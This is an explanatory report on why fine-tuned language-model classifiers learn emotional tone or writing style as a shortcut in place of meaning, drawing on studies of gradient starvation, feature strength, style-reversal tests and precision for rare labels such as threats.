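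Many small tone inputs can produce the same result as one large one. Suppose the single tone input is replaced with nine inputs of size 1, one for each of nine angry words, and the threatening clause still has one input of size 1. Training gives all ten the same weight of 0.1. An angry non-threat then scores 0.9 − 0.1, which is again +0.8, because the nine mildly informative words together outweigh the one clause that determines the label.

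The example depends on tone and content always agreeing in the training data. If the data includes counterexamples, a linear classifier can shrink the weight on tone to cancel the difference in size. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were close to unbiased on data in which the two cues sometimes disagreed. But adding a single layer of nonlinear units created a bias toward the more available cue, and deeper networks had a stronger bias. They also proved that a simplified two-layer network is always biased toward the more available of two equally predictive cues. Language models are deep and nonlinear, so a few counterexamples may not correct them as easily as they would correct this classifier.

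### How one cue can crowd out another

Training also tends to stop once an easy cue works. Each message shifts the parameters in proportion to the model's error, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the correct label. At the start, that probability is about 0.5 for an angry threat, so the error is also about 0.5. Once the model has learned to use anger and the probability has risen to 0.99, the error is 0.01, and the message has about a fiftieth of its original effect. The model then learns little about intentions from the message, even though the message states one.

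*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. The gradient determines the direction and size of each parameter change, and a cue learned early reduces the gradient available for learning slower cues. In one experiment, the researchers altered the brightness of cat and dog pictures so that it revealed the label. A network trained on these pictures didn't properly learn whiskers and body shape, although they were still visible.

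*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, opening a narrow straight gap between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary. The researchers also proved, for a simplified network with two linked features, that strengthening the stronger feature weakens the network's final response to the other. They note that ignoring weaker cues can prevent overfitting if the dominant cue stays reliable in use.

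The company's first training set contains 100 counterexamples, so starvation would be only partial. Suppose the model has learned the best anger-only rule, which gives angry messages a 0.9 probability of being threats and calm ones 0.1. The 900 messages that fit the rule have an error of 0.1 each and the 100 counterexamples have an error of 0.9 each, so each group contributes 90 to the push to learn about stated intentions. The combined push is 180, down from 500 at the start. Without counterexamples, nearly all of this push would disappear as the model became more confident.

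*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to think about when a model moves on to a more complex feature. It treats learning as compression, where the total length to minimize is the description of the rule plus the information still needed to recover the labels. A more complex rule is worth using only if it shortens the label information by more than it lengthens the description of the rule.

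With the best anger-only rule, recovering the company's 1,000 training labels takes about 469 more bits. A rule based on intentions would need almost none, so it gives a shorter total description if the rule itself takes less than 469 bits more to describe. With 10,000 messages in the same proportions, the limit rises to about 4,690 bits. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the correlation unchanged but adds counterexamples, which may make the better rule worth learning. If anger and threats always coincide, the better rule saves nothing, however much data there is. Marty and colleagues found that neural networks moved from one feature to the next in the order their theory predicts on a partly artificial benchmark. Nobody can say how many bits a particular language model needs to encode the concept of a threat, so the theory doesn't predict how much data the company would need.

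### Ranking features by strength

A 2026 study of "feature strength" tested 37 features against each other in a pretrained language model, including emotional tone. Each feature had two opposite values, such as emotional or neutral wording, Spanish or English, and false or accurate claims. For each pair of features, a language model wrote passages with all four combinations of values, and another model checked them. A simple program produced a few of the features instead, such as planted words. These methods worked for 663 of the 666 possible pairs.

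The author then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model, on two opposite combinations and tested it on the other two. For tone and lying, the training passages were emotional falsehoods in one class and neutral truths in the other. Both features predict the label perfectly, so the training data don't indicate which one is intended. Testing on emotional truths and neutral falsehoods shows which one the model learned. The author also ran each pair of features with the training and test combinations swapped, for a total of 1,326 contests.

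The margin of a contest is the average log-odds toward one feature's answer across the two combinations left out of training. The author found that a single number for each feature, its strength $F$, predicts the margin fairly well:

$$\text{margin of } A \text{ over } B \approx F_A - F_B$$

Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. To test this, the author calculated the strengths without one pair of features and then predicted that pair's result. The prediction identified the winner 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models. When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third 98.4% of the time.

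Some of the strongest features affected the entire passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. Developers of safety classifiers often want to detect these properties, most of which depend on what a passage says and whether it is right rather than on how it sounds.

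The classifier sorted passages by tone rather than by whether they were lies, even when the author made the lies as blatant as possible. One test passage described the human skeleton accurately but in gushing language. The classifier put it in the emotional class at +10.4 nats, a probability of about 99.997%. Another passage explained in a flat tone that underground clockwork engines cause the tides, and every sentence in it was false. The classifier put it in the unemotional class at +5.6 nats, or about 99.6%. If a developer had trained this model to detect lies, it would flag true passages written with emotion and miss false ones written flatly.

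Making the losing feature more intense moved fine-tuned models toward it by 3.7 nats on average, which reversed 58% of the closest contests but none of the decisive ones. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, all the safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning, especially harmful advice, but they mostly stayed near the bottom of the ranking. The ranking was similar in four other models, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. Counterexamples could shift the outcome toward the weaker feature, as could prompts that named the intended feature.

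The study only partly supports the idea that fine-tuning picks up tone first because tone runs through the whole text. The author also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal vectors without changing the model. For probes, a feature's strength closely followed how far it moved a passage's average vector, much as size decides the outcome in the two-input example. Fine-tuned models followed this pattern less closely. They responded strongly to some planted words and strings that appeared only once, so fine-tuning can also pick up a short cue first if it is distinctive enough. A threatening clause is short too, but its wording varies between threats, so it is probably harder to learn than a fixed string.

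A single ranking also leaves out some irregularities. The model learned mood when one class was confident and happy and the other was hedged and sad, but it learned confidence when the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones happy. When the competing features were similar in strength, about 40% of training runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every passage the same label.

A person designed the study's experiments, but an AI system did most of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, gives the overall story around an 80% chance of being correct, and worries most about the generated passages. The study also has no feature for threats, and the training data in its main contests contain no counterexamples, which is a harsher condition than in most real datasets. The study is good evidence that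 tone can beat a feature that depends on meaning, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

### A shortcut at work inside a model

Eshuijs and colleagues traced how GPT-2 turns a cue into a label, using an actor's name in a film review as the cue rather than tone. Each of GPT-2's layers contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. The model predicts the label from the last token's vector, so the name can affect the label only if attention heads carry information about it to that token.

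To find which components let the actor's name affect the label, the researchers ran the model on a positive review with a neutral name and on the same review with the name of the actor it had seen in negative reviews. They then copied one component's activations at a time from one run into the other and measured how much the scores for "positive" and "negative" changed. A few attention heads in the last layers, which the researchers called label heads, had by far the largest direct effect. Feed-forward blocks, especially the first, add information about the actor to the name's tokens. The label heads then attend more to those tokens and shift the last token's vector toward one label.

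Although the heads come late in the network, the push toward "negative" comes from the name alone, before the model has combined it with the rest of the review. The push would be much the same whether the sentence around the name was praise or complaint.

This route accounts for much of the error. In one model, replacing a random name with the misleading actor's lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 19.5 percentage points. Keeping the random name but copying in the misleading name's activity along the route from the first feed-forward block to the label heads lowered it by 11 points. Switching off the label heads reduced the average harm done by misleading names from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than a point.

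Very few training examples were enough to create the shortcut. The model that fell from 84% to 54% on positive reviews had seen each planted actor in about 72 of its 24,862 training reviews. With about 24 reviews per actor, accuracy on negative reviews with a misleading name fell by about 15 points for two of the four actors tested and by less than a point for the other two. At that frequency, even an actor who appeared with the expected label only 80% of the time reduced accuracy by 4 points.

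Tone may work differently from names. A name occupies a few neighboring tokens, but anger can come from words throughout a message, and its influence might pass through many heads instead of a few. Even for names, the researchers found that rarer shortcuts involved more components and were harder to locate. They also used the label heads to score individual words in reviews without planted names, and words such as "good" and "bless" scored highly. So single emotional words can push GPT-2 toward a label much as a name does, although in a film review those words are legitimate evidence of the writer's opinion.

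## Experiments in which classifiers followed emotion or style

Other researchers have looked for the same error in classifiers using real comments, reviews and news stories. Their clearest results come from experiments that tie tone to the label during training and then reverse the link in the test, so a classifier that relies on tone gives wrong answers. This section first covers what a fine-tuned classifier responds to when emotion is its actual target.

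### What an emotion classifier detects

A classifier that labels "I am furious" as angry may have detected anger, or only the word "furious". Keeman (2026) wrote the 192 short stories in *AIPsy-Affect* to separate the two. They cover eight emotions, including rage, grief and admiration, and no story contains a word that names its emotion or a close synonym. Each has a neutral version with the same characters and objects and about the same length. In one rage story, a man finds that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother signed the withdrawals. He picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by 4%, and the man picks up his phone to check the account before updating a spreadsheet.

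Keeman gave the stories to a small relative of BERT that had already been fine-tuned on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labeled by emotion. The classifier gave the stories an average probability of 0.439 of being emotional, compared with 0.236 for their neutral counterparts. A separate set of 48 milder stories averaged 0.287. So the classifier picked up some of the emotion from the situation alone.

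The classifier was much worse at identifying which emotion a story conveyed. Its top answer was correct for 5.2% of the 192 stories (about 10), while random guessing among its seven labels would be correct 14.3% of the time. On 90 other texts, which contained emotion words as the stories did not, it was correct 82.5% of the time.

For most of the eight emotions, the probability was concentrated on disgust, which Keeman interprets as a general response to something disturbing. Disgust can't have been the top answer every time, because it would then have been correct for the 24 loathing stories, or 12.5%, if loathing counts as disgust. The average probability of being emotional was 0.439, which leaves more than half for "neutral", so many of the wrong answers were probably "neutral".

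The stories resemble calm threats, such as "I know when you leave work, and I will be there", which is also menacing without any angry words. If the company's classifier learned anger the way this one learned emotions, its shortcut would be angry vocabulary rather than anger in general, and it would miss cold, controlled fury.

The gap between 5.2% and 82.5% probably overstates how much the classifier depends on emotion words, because the two figures come from different texts rather than the same texts with and without those words. Keeman alone wrote the stories, all in the third person, unlike the Reddit comments the classifier learned from. The eight emotions also don't match the seven labels. Vigilance, for instance, has no obvious counterpart. But even if half the stories had no correct answer, 10 correct out of the other 96 would still be below chance.

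The smaller gap, between 0.439 and 0.236, is also questionable because the fine-tuned classifier may have relied partly on grim vocabulary. A simple program that adds up sentiment scores for individual words also rated the stories differently from their twins. Its scores were affected by words such as "death" and "wrong", which describe the situation rather than a feeling.

Larger language models do represent specific emotions in such stories, so the small classifier's failure is not a limit of language models in general. In earlier work with 96 such stories, Keeman trained simple probes on the internal vectors of six models. The probes separated emotional from neutral stories perfectly, and they identified the specific emotion only 1% to 7% less well than in texts with emotion words.

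Fine-tuning tends to pick up whatever is easiest to extract from a model, so it matters which emotional distinctions are most prominent inside the model. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, put 36,308 GoEmotions comments through seven open models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. They grouped the resulting vectors by similarity, without using the emotion labels, and varied the number of groups from 2 to 35. In all seven models, the groups were most distinct when there were two, which roughly separated positive from negative feeling. Matching these two groups to positive and negative comments gave an accuracy of 78% to 84%, averaged over the two kinds of comment.

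Probes trained to recover all 28 labels (27 emotions and neutral) could still pick up the finer distinctions, with an average F1 of 0.36 to 0.40, compared with 0.62 to 0.65 for four broad sentiment classes. Related emotions such as fear and nervousness often fell into the same group. Anger and disgust did too, which loosely fits Keeman's result.

Iyer and colleagues didn't fine-tune these models, and they extracted the vectors after a prompt that asked for the emotion, which may have made emotion more prominent. Some of the grouping by related emotions was also less consistent under a different clustering method. Still, if general negativity is the easiest emotional property to extract, a threat classifier might learn it before anger. The classifier would then also flag sad and frightened messages, including some from employees reporting threats they had received.

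### Reversing the link between style and label

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues directly tested the effect of formality on classifiers. They took GoEmotions comments labelled neutral, amusement, joy or excitement and used Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, to rewrite them in a formal or casual style. In the training set, neutral comments were always casual and excited ones always formal. A third of the amused comments and two thirds of the joyful ones were formal. One test set kept this pattern and another reversed it, so that neutral comments were formal and excited ones casual.

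Across five training runs, a fine-tuned BERT correctly classified an average of 89.1% of comments when the pattern held and 30.2% when Zhou and colleagues reversed it.

BERT's F1, averaged over the four labels, was 0.805 when the pattern held. A classifier that used only formality could distinguish only two kinds of input, so it could give at most two of the labels and its average F1 could be no higher than 0.5. BERT must therefore have learned a good deal about the emotions themselves, yet its F1 fell to 0.313 when formality was misleading. A threat classifier could similarly detect stated intentions fairly well, pass every routine test, and still follow the tone when the two conflict.

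Imitations of Shakespeare and Hemingway lowered accuracy almost as much as formality did. It fell from 73.7% to 18.7%, which is worse than random guessing among four labels. Planting a word had an effect of similar size. When the cue was the word "honestly", accuracy fell from 91.4% to 20.3%, but it fell only to 50.2% when the cue could be any of 15 phrases with roughly the same meaning.

The effect also depends on the task. On Yelp reviews with ratings of one to five stars, reversing the link between rating and formality lowered BERT's accuracy from 60.8% to 41.5%. Weakening the link in the training data made the drop smaller in most cases.

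Larger models had the same problem. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and their average F1 on the emotion task fell from between 0.71 and 0.75 to between 0.35 and 0.42. On Yelp, the smallest Llama 2 model fell only from 0.648 to 0.618, but the newer Llama 3 fell from 0.646 to 0.395.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting may have changed the correct label of some texts. For example, an excited comment rewritten in formal prose might no longer sound excited. The exact size of the fall is therefore uncertain, but changed labels seem unlikely to explain most of it, because a single planted word had much the same effect.

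The link between sentiment and false news is more natural than the artificial one between formality and excitement, and some earlier researchers deliberately gave their false-news detectors sentiment information to improve accuracy. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that this is risky because a story's emotional tone doesn't make it true or false.

Wan and colleagues first used stories as people had written them. They labeled the sentiment of each story in 16 datasets with an automatic classifier and set the neutral ones aside. In the training set, all the true stories had one sentiment and all the false stories had the other, and the test set reversed this pairing. For comparison, they trained the same detectors on an equal number of randomly chosen stories.

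The table gives the percentage of test stories that BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same type, classified correctly after each kind of training. It leaves out RumourEval, which had nine test texts. BERT got all nine wrong after both kinds of training.

| Dataset | Average words per text | Test texts | BERT, random / linked training | DeBERTa, random / linked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
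| NQ-Misinfo | 11 | 10 | 100 / 10 | 90 / 30 |
| Pheme | 14 | 29 | 86 / 7 | 90 / 31 |
| Twitter15 | 13 | 20 | 85 / 15 | 85 / 35 |
| Twitter16 | 13 | 8 | 88 / 13 | 75 / 25 |
| MultiLingual | 33 | 35 | 40 / 9 | 69 / 26 |
| Streaming-Misinfo | 12 | 26 | 12 / 8 | 50 / 12 |
| COCO | 46 | 50 | 74 / 46 | 82 / 66 |
| Tianchi | 543 | 14 | 64 / 29 | 57 / 43 |
| FakeNews | 122 | 16 | 0 / 56 | 100 / 88 |
| Celebrity | 424 | 9 | 78 / 56 | 89 / 78 |
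| AntiVax | 18 | 51 | 86 / 73 | 96 / 90 |
| Politifact | 1,093 | 20 | 95 / 80 | 90 / 85 |
| Kaggle1 | 410 | 23 | 100 / 70 | 100 / 96 |
| Kaggle2 | 438 | 44 | 98 / 91 | 100 / 100 |
| Gossipcop | 767 | 21 | 71 / 29 | 48 / 57 |

No single row is strong evidence. BERT's drop from 88% to 13% on Twitter16 is a change from seven correct answers to one. Wan and colleagues report the best of five runs, and some comparison scores are odd, such as BERT's 0% on FakeNews after random training. DeBERTa's score did not fall on Kaggle2, and it rose on Gossipcop.

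Across the rows, the falls seem to be larger on shorter texts. DeBERTa's six largest falls are all on datasets that average 33 words or fewer per text, and BERT's four largest are on datasets that average 14 or fewer. Long articles probably contain other cues, such as subject and source, that are at least as easy to use as sentiment. AntiVax, a set of tweets about vaccines, is an exception, with short texts but small falls. Wan and colleagues made NQ-Misinfo and Streaming-Misinfo by turning questions into short statements with a right or wrong answer filled in. Detectors normally do little better than guessing on these statements, so the models had hardly any useful cues besides sentiment.

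Wan and colleagues kept the pretrained BERT and DeBERTa models fixed and trained only a small classifier on top. The results therefore show that the pretrained vectors already contain sentiment in a form that a classifier can easily use, much as Grunenwald and colleagues found for actors' names.

For a second experiment, Wan and colleagues had Llama 3 rewrite each text in positive and negative versions, and in formal and informal ones. A tweet about a shark on a Houston freeway became "a fin-tastic surprise" in the positive version and "absolutely disgusting" in the negative. Because every text existed in both versions, they could use the full test sets and average over both ways of pairing sentiment with truth. True and false texts were about equally common, so guessing would score about 50%. The figures are average accuracy over the 16 datasets.

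| Detector | Original texts | Sentiment link reversed | Formality link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained | 78.1% | 9.1% | 8.8% |
| DeBERTa, trained | 80.2% | 19.2% | 6.7% |
| Mistral, prompted only | 53.9% | 51.9% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3, prompted only | 58.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% |

A score of 9% is much worse than guessing and close to the 0% that a detector using only sentiment would get. Accuracy changed only slightly when Wan and colleagues rewrote the texts without linking style to truth, so rewriting alone does not explain the low score. Three experts also compared pairs of texts, and their judgments indicated that rewriting had mostly preserved the facts.

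Three detectors built to resist this kind of bias did little better, scoring between 8.9% and 17.0%. The trained detectors also became more confident as their predictions got worse, so a high probability did not mean a prediction was reliable.

BERT scored 7.0% when the versions differed only in whether their vocabulary was simple or complex, so the effect in this experiment was not specific to emotion. Any consistent difference in how texts are written seems to work as a shortcut if it always matches the label in the training data.

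The small changes for Mistral and Llama 3 may be due to a lack of training on the linked examples and not to the kind of model. Without that training, the models had no opportunity to learn the link, and with scores not far above 50%, they had little accuracy to lose. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on texts with linked styles, it did learn the shortcut. Wan and colleagues take the small changes as evidence that these models use deeper meaning, but the lack of training and the low scores are a simpler explanation.

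Wan and colleagues tested whether a false-news detector had learned sentiment, since a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show what a detector has learned instead. They measured how well DeBERTa classified sentiment before and after they trained it to detect false news on texts whose sentiment was linked to whether they were true or false. The test texts were 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples from each of two unrelated collections. The training included no sentiment labels, but it raised DeBERTa's accuracy at recognizing sentiment by up to 26.7%, which showed that the detector had learned sentiment.

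### Distress and stigma in texts as people wrote them

In the reversal experiments, researchers chose or created the link between tone and label. Suicide-risk data can already contain such a link, because people at high risk usually write in distress, although many people at lower risk do too.

In *Weakly-Supervised Methods for Suicide Risk Assessment*, Yang, Zhang and Muresan (2021) trained BERT to sort users of the forum r/SuicideWatch into four levels of risk. They had few examples of the middle levels, so they added some users of r/depression and labeled them all as medium risk. This raised the average F1 from 0.427 to 0.498. The improved model was still poor at identifying low-risk users, with an F1 of 0.273 compared with 0.627 for high-risk users.

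Yang and colleagues quote a post by a low-risk user whom their model rated as high-risk. The post expresses sadness, loneliness and a loss of interest in living, but it ends with "i dont think ill do it". They conclude that "massive negative expressions" can fool the model if it doesn't account for what the person intends. The anger detector made the same kind of mistake, with anger instead of despair. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of their model's errors were of this kind.

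The wrong risk level may also have come from how the text was cleaned. Before training, Yang and colleagues removed stop words, the very common words that programs often discard because they seem to carry little meaning. Lists of stop words usually include "I", "do" and "it", and many include "not" and "don't". Removing them may have deleted most of the sentence in which the writer backed away from suicide while keeping "sadness", "lonely" and "diseased". If so, the model lacked much of the content that defines the risk level, and the error would not show that fine-tuning favors emotional tone. The remedy would be to keep the stop words.

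A classifier that follows emotional tone may miss stigma, which is often expressed without hostile language. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected 470 news excerpts and Reddit posts that mention one of six conditions, including depression and schizophrenia. Psychologists and psychology students judged that 87 of them (18.5%) contained stigma, such as describing people with a condition as dangerous, incompetent or pitiable.

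Baes and colleagues then ran four existing classifiers on the texts. Two measured sentiment, one in the text as a whole and one toward the condition itself, and the other two measured hate speech and toxicity. None of their outputs had a statistically significant association with stigma. The toxicity score came closest to being useful. It was higher for a randomly chosen text with stigma than for a randomly chosen text without it about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

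So a developer can't use a classifier for hostile or negative tone in place of a stigma classifier. The result doesn't show that a classifier trained on stigma would rely on tone. It may also understate how closely tone and stigma go together in ordinary text, because Baes and colleagues looked for difficult cases, including texts on which models disagreed.

One stigma classifier was a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen with 7 billion parameters. It was trained on interviews in which a chatbot asked people about a fictional character with depression. The classifier was 91.7% accurate on other interviews of this kind and 30.6% accurate on news and Reddit texts. It flagged about 76% of the news and Reddit texts as containing stigma. Only 16.5% of those it flagged did contain stigma, slightly less than if it had flagged texts at random, and it missed about a third of the texts with stigma.

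Baes and colleagues suggest that the classifier had learned superficial cues, such as judgmental talk about mental illness, but they didn't test which ones. The interviews differ from news and Reddit in many respects besides tone, so the result is evidence that the classifier used a shortcut, but not that the shortcut was tone. The task is also hard for people. Before discussing their differences, annotators agreed unanimously on whether a text contained stigma only 66% of the time.

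Baes and colleagues also prompted general language models without fine-tuning them, and these models' errors are more suggestive. GPT-5.5 flagged about 57% of the texts when the prompt only named the task. False alarms from these models included a question about whether cannabis use could lead to schizophrenia and a news report about disruptive behavior in classrooms during a mental health crisis. Words such as "outbursts" and "lashing out" in the news report may have misled the models.

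The models also missed stigma in gentle or hopeful language. One writer looked forward to a recovery meeting after staying away out of shame about drinking. Another, asking for advice, mentioned that a parent called their ADHD an excuse. Baes and colleagues conclude that the models were sensitive to negativity but applied the definition of stigma less consistently. They chose these examples by hand to illustrate kinds of error, not to show how common each kind is.

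With a short definition of stigma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised 102 false alarms and missed 40 texts that contained stigma. Adding examples and a detailed rule for what counts as stigma reduced the false alarms to 47 but increased the misses to 56. Total errors fell from 142 to 103, but the model missed some subtle cases it had caught with the short definition.

### How often classifiers in use make this mistake

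The reversal experiments show that a classifier can learn to rely on tone when tone predicts the labels in its training data. In the most extreme of them, tone predicted the label perfectly during training and suggested the wrong label for every test text. The company's situation is less extreme because its training data include some counterexamples and tone doesn't suggest the wrong label for every message it receives.

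Of the 100,000 messages in the earlier example, 5,010 have a tone that disagrees with their label. Suppose a classifier got only 9% of these right, as BERT did in the sentiment reversal, and made no other mistakes. It would still classify about 95% of all the messages correctly. So a score on reversed data is a poor estimate of overall accuracy in use, and a classifier can rely on tone even if its overall accuracy is high.

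Estimating how often the mistake happens in practice requires knowing how often tone and label disagree in the texts a classifier receives, and how often it misclassifies those texts. None of these experiments measured both. Wan and colleagues' first experiment used stories as people wrote them, but sorted them so that sentiment and truth always agreed in training. Baes and colleagues also used real texts, but chose many of them because they were difficult. Yang and colleagues published one telling example but no count. The closest thing to a field measurement outside the question of tone is Wiegand and colleagues' test on 500 random tweets about football and sport, in which the topic caused the false alarms.

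A direct measurement would require people to label a random sample of a working classifier's texts for both tone and the target concept. The sample would have to be very large for threats. If 0.2% of messages are threats and a tenth of those are calm, 10,000 random messages would contain about 20 threats, only two of them calm.

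## Why rare labels suffer most from false alarms

The company's 100,000 messages contain 499 non-threats for every threat, so a classifier that wrongly flags just 1% of the non-threats produces about five false alarms for each real threat. If the classifier relies on anger, most of those false alarms are angry messages. Because threats are rare, the model also has few examples of them to learn from, which makes it more likely to learn to detect anger instead.

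### How precision depends on prevalence

Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate. Out of $N$ messages, $N\pi$ are threats, and the classifier flags $N\pi R$ of them. It also flags $N(1-\pi)F$ of the non-threats. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and $N$ cancels out:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

When threats become rarer, precision changes but recall and the false positive rate do not, because recall depends only on the threats and the false positive rate only on the non-threats. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (Bulgakov and Turchin, 2026) uses the same formula to show that precision falls toward zero as prevalence does, unless the false positive rate is extremely small.

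Even a good classifier loses a lot of precision when the label is rare. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes a fine-tuned BERT filter that caught 98.66% of spam text messages and wrongly flagged 0.82% of legitimate ones. Its precision was 99.18% on a test set that was half spam, but would be 86.36% if 5% of messages were spam. If spam were as rare as the company's threats, at 0.2%, the formula gives a precision of 19%.

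### Which messages cause the false alarms

The false positive rate is an average over different kinds of non-threat. If $a$ is the share of non-threats that are angry, then

$$F = a\,F_{\text{angry}} + (1-a)\,F_{\text{calm}}$$

Suppose the company's classifier has learned something about intentions but still relies heavily on anger. It catches 90% of threats but wrongly flags 40% of angry non-threats and only 0.1% of calm ones. As before, 5% of non-threats are angry. The last column shows a second classifier that flags only 4% of angry non-threats but catches slightly fewer threats.

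| | Messages | Flagged by the first classifier | Flagged by the second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 200 | 180 (90%) | 170 (85%) |
| Angry non-threats | 4,990 | 1,996 (40%) | 200 (4%) |
| Calm non-threats | 94,810 | 95 (0.1%) | 95 (0.1%) |
| Precision | | 7.9% | 36.6% |

The first classifier raises about 2,091 false alarms, and 95% of them come from the 5% of non-threats that are angry. Its overall false positive rate is only 2.1% and its accuracy is 97.9%, although a program that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate. If half the test set were threats and the non-threats had the same mix of angry and calm, the classifier's precision would be 97.7%.

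Removing every false alarm on calm messages would raise the first classifier's precision only from 7.9% to 8.3%. Lowering the false alarm rate on angry messages raises precision to 36.6%, even though the classifier then misses ten more threats. Moderators then read about 2.7 flagged messages for each threat they find, instead of 12.6. Developers can try to lower this rate by training on more counterexamples.

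A test set can hide the problem even if the developer corrects for prevalence. If the test set's non-threats came from an unusually calm source, where 0.5% of messages are angry, the first classifier's false positive rate on that test set would be 0.3% instead of 2.1%. The developer would then expect a precision of 38% in use, but the actual precision would be 7.9%.

*Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) measures false positive rates on a different task, deciding whether two company names belong to the same corporate group. One method, which compares three-letter fragments, made no false matches on random pairs of unrelated companies, but its false positive rate was 4.6% on unrelated pairs that shared a distinctive word. The paper warns that a test with random pairs alone "would report a precision no practitioner will observe".

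Whether a precision of 7.9% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Bulgakov and Turchin calculate the saving from acting on a classifier's predictions, as a share of the cost of doing nothing:

$$\text{saving} = R\left(e - \frac{k}{\text{precision}}\right)$$

Here $e$ is the chance that acting on a true alarm prevents the harm, and $k$ is the cost of acting on one flag divided by the cost of the harm. If $e$ is one half, the first classifier saves money only if acting on a flag costs less than about 4% of what the harm costs. Having a moderator read the message would probably cost less than that. Suspending the sender's account might cost more, especially if the company counts the cost to people it suspends wrongly.

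### Measured results for rare events

In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) reports separate error rates for common and rare labels. Meher fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, to sort descriptions of terrorist incidents into nine types of attack, and compared it with ConfliBERT, a model pretrained on texts about armed conflict. The three rarest types were hijackings, hostage-taking in barricaded buildings and unarmed assaults, each making up less than 1% of the labels in the test set.

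| Model | Attack types | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Common | 84.0% | 5.6% | 80.8% |
| ModernBERT | Three rarest | 25.9% | 0.3% | 36.6% |
| ConfliBERT | Common | 83.0% | 3.7% | 86.2% |
| ConfliBERT | Three rarest | 53.3% | 0.1% | 73.8% |

ModernBERT's false positive rate was far lower on the rare types than on the common ones, yet its precision was less than half as high. With a false positive rate of 5.6%, its precision on the rare types would have been about 3%. Low recall also reduced precision. If the model had caught 84% of the rare events with the same number of false alarms, its precision would have been about 65%.

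ConfliBERT's precision on the rare types was twice as high, so rarity alone doesn't determine precision. Meher attributes the difference to pretraining on conflict texts, which helps most when labeled examples are scarce. Some of the gap may have other causes, because Meher used ConfliBERT's published scores instead of retraining it under identical conditions. Many of the errors were confusions between similar types, such as assassinations and armed assaults, which reports often describe in similar words, and none concerned tone itself.

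### Too few examples to pin down the definition

Low prevalence would reduce precision even if the model had been trained on many examples of threats. Rare labels usually also have few positive training examples, and those few may fit several definitions equally well.

Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, illustrate this with a yes-or-no feature that has nothing to do with the label and occurs in half of all examples. The probability that all $n$ positives have the same value of this feature is

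$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2^{1-n}$$

With ten positives, the chance that a feature of this kind matches all of them is 1 in 512. A language model represents many features, and among 1,000 independent ones of this kind, about two would match all ten by chance.

Anger is far more likely to match every positive example, because it accompanies most threats. If 90% of threats are angry, a random sample of $n$ threats has a $0.9^n$ chance of containing no calm one, which is 35% for ten threats, 12% for 20 and 0.5% for 50. If the training data contains no calm threat, "an angry message" describes the positive examples just as well as "a message that states an intention to harm someone".

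Non-threatening training examples can teach the classifier that an angry message isn't necessarily a threat, but only if some of them are angry. Since 5% of non-threats are angry, a random sample of 100 contains about five angry messages. Hackstein and Bender note the same limit for other cues that rarely appear in negative examples, such as copyright tags in pictures.

They also tested the effect of extra negatives on medical images. They used 100 positives and arranged the data so that one hospital supplied 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. Adding negatives at first improved average accuracy across the four combinations of hospital and label. Accuracy fell at 30 negatives per positive, which they attribute to the imbalance disrupting training. The experiment used only images, so the best ratio for text could be quite different.

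### What oversampling and class weights do

Developers often try to correct for rarity by oversampling, showing the model the rare examples more often, or by using class weights, which multiply the loss on each rare example. Giving every threat a weight of 499 has the same effect on average as including 499 copies of it. With either method, the model learns as if half of all messages were threats.

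For a model that estimates probabilities well, this adds the natural logarithm of the weight, here 6.2 nats, to every message's log-odds. An angry message with a 3.5% chance of being a threat now scores 94.7%, and a calm one with a 0.02% chance scores 9.5%. The order of the messages stays the same, so a threshold of 50% on the new scores flags exactly the messages that a threshold of 0.2% would flag on the old ones.

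Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) found this shift in clinical data. In *Tipping the Balance*, they retrained models on ten medical datasets after balancing the two classes in three ways. Balancing generally did not help the models rank patients by risk, and it made their probabilities less accurate. One model predicted undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people in the data had. With oversampling, the model ranked people as well as before, but its calibration intercept, which measures a general over- or underestimate of risk, moved from −0.20 to −3.27. This change of about 3.1 nats is close to the 3.2 expected from the change in prevalence.

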